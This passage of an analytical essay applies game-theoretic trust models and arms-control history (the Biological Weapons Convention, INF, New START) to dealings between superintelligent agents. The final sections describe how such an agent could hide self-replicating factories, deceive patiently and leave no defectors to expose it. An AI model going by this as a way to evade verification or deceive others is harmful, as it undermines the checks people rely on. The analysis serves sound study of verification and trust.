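A small first deal does not screen out a patient deceiver. Suppose an untrustworthy A gains 1.5 by cheating in the small deal and 15 by cheating in the full one. If B will go ahead with the full deal after a successful first step, A does better to behave well in the small deal and cheat in the full one. Both types of A then pass the test, so B learns nothing and the threshold for the full deal is again 6/7. If B started out half sure of A, a passed test would raise its trust to 6/7 only if at most one in six deceivers passed.

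Kydd's solution is to make the first step large enough to tempt a deceiver to cheat immediately, but small enough that a trustworthy agent will risk taking it. A deceiver that waits also runs a risk, because its rival may be another deceiver that cheats first. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, use a version where a trustworthy agent gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperator, while for an untrustworthy agent these payoffs are reversed. Either type loses 1 if its rival exploits it. If each agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other is trustworthy, the first step must be at least 20 percent as large as the second, or deceivers would cooperate in it too, and at most 25 percent as large, or trustworthy agents would refuse it. In this version, some suitable first step exists however little the agents trust each other.

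That is not true of every deceiver. Kydd's result requires trustworthy agents to be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In Yoder and Haynes's version, the best outcome is worth 2 to both types. But in the earlier example, a trustworthy agent that passes the test can gain 10, while a deceiver can gain 15. Suppose the deceiver also gets 10 from mutual cooperation and loses 30 if its rival exploits it. With 60 percent trust on each side, the first step must be between 60 and 67 percent as large as the second to make deceivers reveal themselves without being too dangerous for trustworthy agents to accept. (If it is 60 percent as large, a deceiver expects 5.4 whether it cheats at once or waits.) Once trust falls below 6/11, or about 55 percent, any first step large enough to expose deceivers is too dangerous for trustworthy agents.

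The agents could use more than two steps. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, studied long partnerships in which the two sides jointly set the stakes and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray the other. He found an equilibrium in which they start with small stakes, and showed that it is the only one that satisfies a strong condition on renegotiation.

How fast the stakes rise affects when a deceiver cheats. Suppose a deceiver gains nothing from honest cooperation, has a discount factor of 0.9 per step, and could gain 1.5 by cheating today. If the next step is ten times as large, it waits. If the next step is only 10 percent larger, cheating then would bring 1.65, which is worth 1.485 today, so it cheats now, while little is at stake. Raising the stakes tenfold in 10 percent steps takes 25 increases. With a discount factor of 0.99, each increase must be about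 1 percent or less for the deceiver to cheat early, and a tenfold rise takes about 230 increases. Superintelligent agents might care about the distant future nearly as much as the present, in which case trust would grow very slowly. A deceiver that also profits from honest cooperation is even harder to tempt into cheating early, because it earns something while it waits.

Kydd later used his model to explain how Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the United States in the late 1980s. Gorbachev took dramatic, often unilateral steps to withdraw from Europe, which would have required an expansionist leader to give up too much. The account is plausible, but such a model can fit almost any history under some set of assumed beliefs and preferences.

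Yoder and Haynes tested the model more directly by having people play the game in a laboratory. As predicted, trustworthy players identified each other best when the stakes of the first step were intermediate, but the effect was much smaller than the model implies. Pairs of trustworthy players often failed to cooperate even under the best conditions. Low initial trust made cooperation much harder, though in theory a smaller first step should have made up for it. Superintelligent agents might draw better conclusions from each other's behaviour than these players. Still, A has a reason to send a risky signal only if it expects B to interpret the signal correctly.

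### Deals that need less trust

Agents can also design an agreement so that betrayal does less harm or brings less profit. For example, each agent could deposit collateral with a third party, which would give a cheater's deposit to the victim. Suppose A is untrustworthy and would gain 15 by exploiting B but 10 by cooperating. A will still keep the deal if it expects B to do the same and values its own deposit at more than 5. The deposit only has to exceed A's extra profit from cheating, which is far smaller than B's loss would be. B doesn't need to know whether A is trustworthy, but it does need a good estimate of how much more A would gain by cheating, and the third party must be able to detect the betrayal and resist an attack.

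Without a third party, A could leave something it values within B's reach as collateral. The collateral should be worth much more to A than to B, or B might take it. Data would be a poor choice because A could keep a secret copy.

Agents can also trade in small simultaneous parts, much like the gradual transfers to a joint successor. The danger is that an agent may cheat on the last part, because it has no later exchange to lose. One way around this is to make each part smaller than the last. Suppose A has copper and B has the same amount of iron, and each values a unit of what it receives at 2 and a unit of what it gives up at 1. In every exchange they trade 40 percent of whatever is left. If 100 units of each remain, an agent that takes its 40 units and hands over nothing gains an extra 40 in value but loses a profit of 60 on the rest, so a patient agent does better by continuing. They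 have to stop eventually, but by then the remainder may be so small that even a slight benefit from parting on good terms outweighs the gain from cheating.

This works for metal, which each side can test on arrival. It doesn't help if the agreement requires A to give up one indivisible thing, such as the only weapon that could destroy B.

Physical separation gives the target of an attack time to react. Suppose A and B agree to keep their forces ten light-years apart. If A launches a fleet at 90 percent of the speed of light, light from the launch reaches B about thirteen months before the fleet does. B can check that A is complying by watching the space between them, without inspecting A's factories or reading its mind. But at 99 percent, the warning shrinks to about five weeks, and A might find a way to hide the launch. Distance also makes it harder for B to see what A is building.

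Strong defences reduce the trust an agent needs by reducing what it can lose. If defences reduce B's loss when betrayed from 30 to 1, B's trust threshold falls from 6/7 to 1/6. Building mainly defensive weapons can also show peaceful intentions, because it would limit an expansionist's ability to attack. But some defences, such as a shield that protects A from retaliation, also make it safer for A to strike first.

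Finally, agents can limit things that are easy to count, even if these aren't what they fear most. Lower limits require stricter verification, because the same number of hidden weapons gives a larger advantage. Suppose each side may have 1,000 weapons, an agent's chance of winning a war equals its share of all the weapons, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. If agent A hides 50 extra weapons, its chance of winning rises to 51 percent. War is then worth 0.46 to A, less than the 0.5 it gets from an even settlement. But if the limit is 100, the same 50 hidden weapons raise A's chance to 60 percent, and war is worth 0.55, more than the settlement.

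### What "adequate" verification meant

American arms-control negotiators in the 1970s considered verification adequate if it would reveal any violation large enough to affect the military balance, early enough for the United States to respond. They did not expect to catch every violation. The Reagan administration preferred the word "effective", but Paul Nitze, an adviser who had helped negotiate with the Soviet Union over intermediate-range missiles, defined it in much the same way in 1988. The aim was to deny the other side any benefit from cheating.

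By this standard, whether verification is adequate depends on speed as well as accuracy. If A can secretly build ten missiles a month, and B needs six months to notice and another twelve to catch up, then A will have at most 180 extra missiles before B can match them. With a limit of 1,000 each and the same cost of war, this gives A a 54 percent chance of winning, so war is worth 0.49 to A. Verification is barely adequate, even though A could cheat for half a year without B noticing.

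### Three treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspections. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969. It saw little military use for them and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it thought it had little to lose if others cheated.

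The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme soon after signing the treaty banning such weapons, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. According to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026), the treaty now binds 189 countries and still has no independent inspection body.

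The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had some of the most intrusive inspections the superpowers ever accepted, and they had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991. Because the treaty banned a whole class of missile, inspectors didn't have to count how many remained. Finding even one after the deadline would have proved a violation.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. American intelligence officials said that Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and over shorter distances from a mobile one, so that each test resembled something the treaty allowed. Even if the inspections had continued, they might not have found the new missile, because inspectors could visit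 only the places on an agreed list.

New START, which entered into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. Satellites can observe missile silos and bombers, but they can't see how many warheads a missile carries, so the treaty provided for inspections at nuclear bases and regular exchanges of data.

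The United States and Russia halted New START inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia refused to restart them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, though it promised to respect the treaty's main limits. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors. It detected no Russian breakout from the limits, but it reported in three consecutive annual reports that without inspections it could not confirm that Russia was complying with the warhead limit.

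New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's main limits for another year without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The United States never formally answered. On 11 February, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

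This arrangement requires little trust only if neither side can gain much before the other reacts. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, warned senators that if the United States began to expand its deployed forces, Russia could quickly pull ahead by loading extra warheads onto its missiles. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports that the analyst Nikolai Sokov thought an informal arrangement without inspections would be largely symbolic but might still provide a very small degree of predictability.

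No replacement is in sight. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

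These cases fit the idea that a treaty without inspections makes cheating more likely, but they don't isolate the effect of inspections. The Soviet Union accepted the INF inspections when its relations with the United States were improving, and Russia ended the New START inspections when relations were very bad. Inspections may be partly a result of trust, in which case two hostile agents can't rely on inspections as a substitute for trust.

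### Would superintelligent agents be like states?

The United States could tolerate some uncertainty about Soviet weapons because missiles take time to build and a few extra ones would not have decided a war. A superintelligent agent might build much faster. If A hid a factory that built a copy of itself every month, and every copy did the same, A would have more than 260,000 factories after the eighteen months in the earlier example. B's verification would be adequate only if it could find the first few factories.

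States also struggle to keep secrets because they rely on people, who can reveal them. The defector Vladimir Pasechnik exposed a Soviet biological weapons programme whose scale satellites and spies had failed to measure. If copies of A do all of A's work and share its goals, B may never have a defector to learn from.

Superintelligent agents could choose the size of each step in a partnership much more precisely than diplomats can. They might also design new industries so that rivals could easily count the output, whereas arms-control negotiators had to work with factories and bases designed for secrecy.

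The largest difference could be how much a victim stands to lose. During the Cold War, each superpower had missile submarines that could survive a surprise attack and strike back, so a modest violation could not have won a war. Agents spread across many star systems might be able to protect themselves similarly, by hiding forces where no single attack could destroy them all. But verification is supposed to find hidden forces. The superpowers got around this by counting submarines as they were built and then letting them hide at sea. This worked because a submarine can't build more submarines while it is hiding, but a superintelligent agent's forces might be able to build more of themselves.
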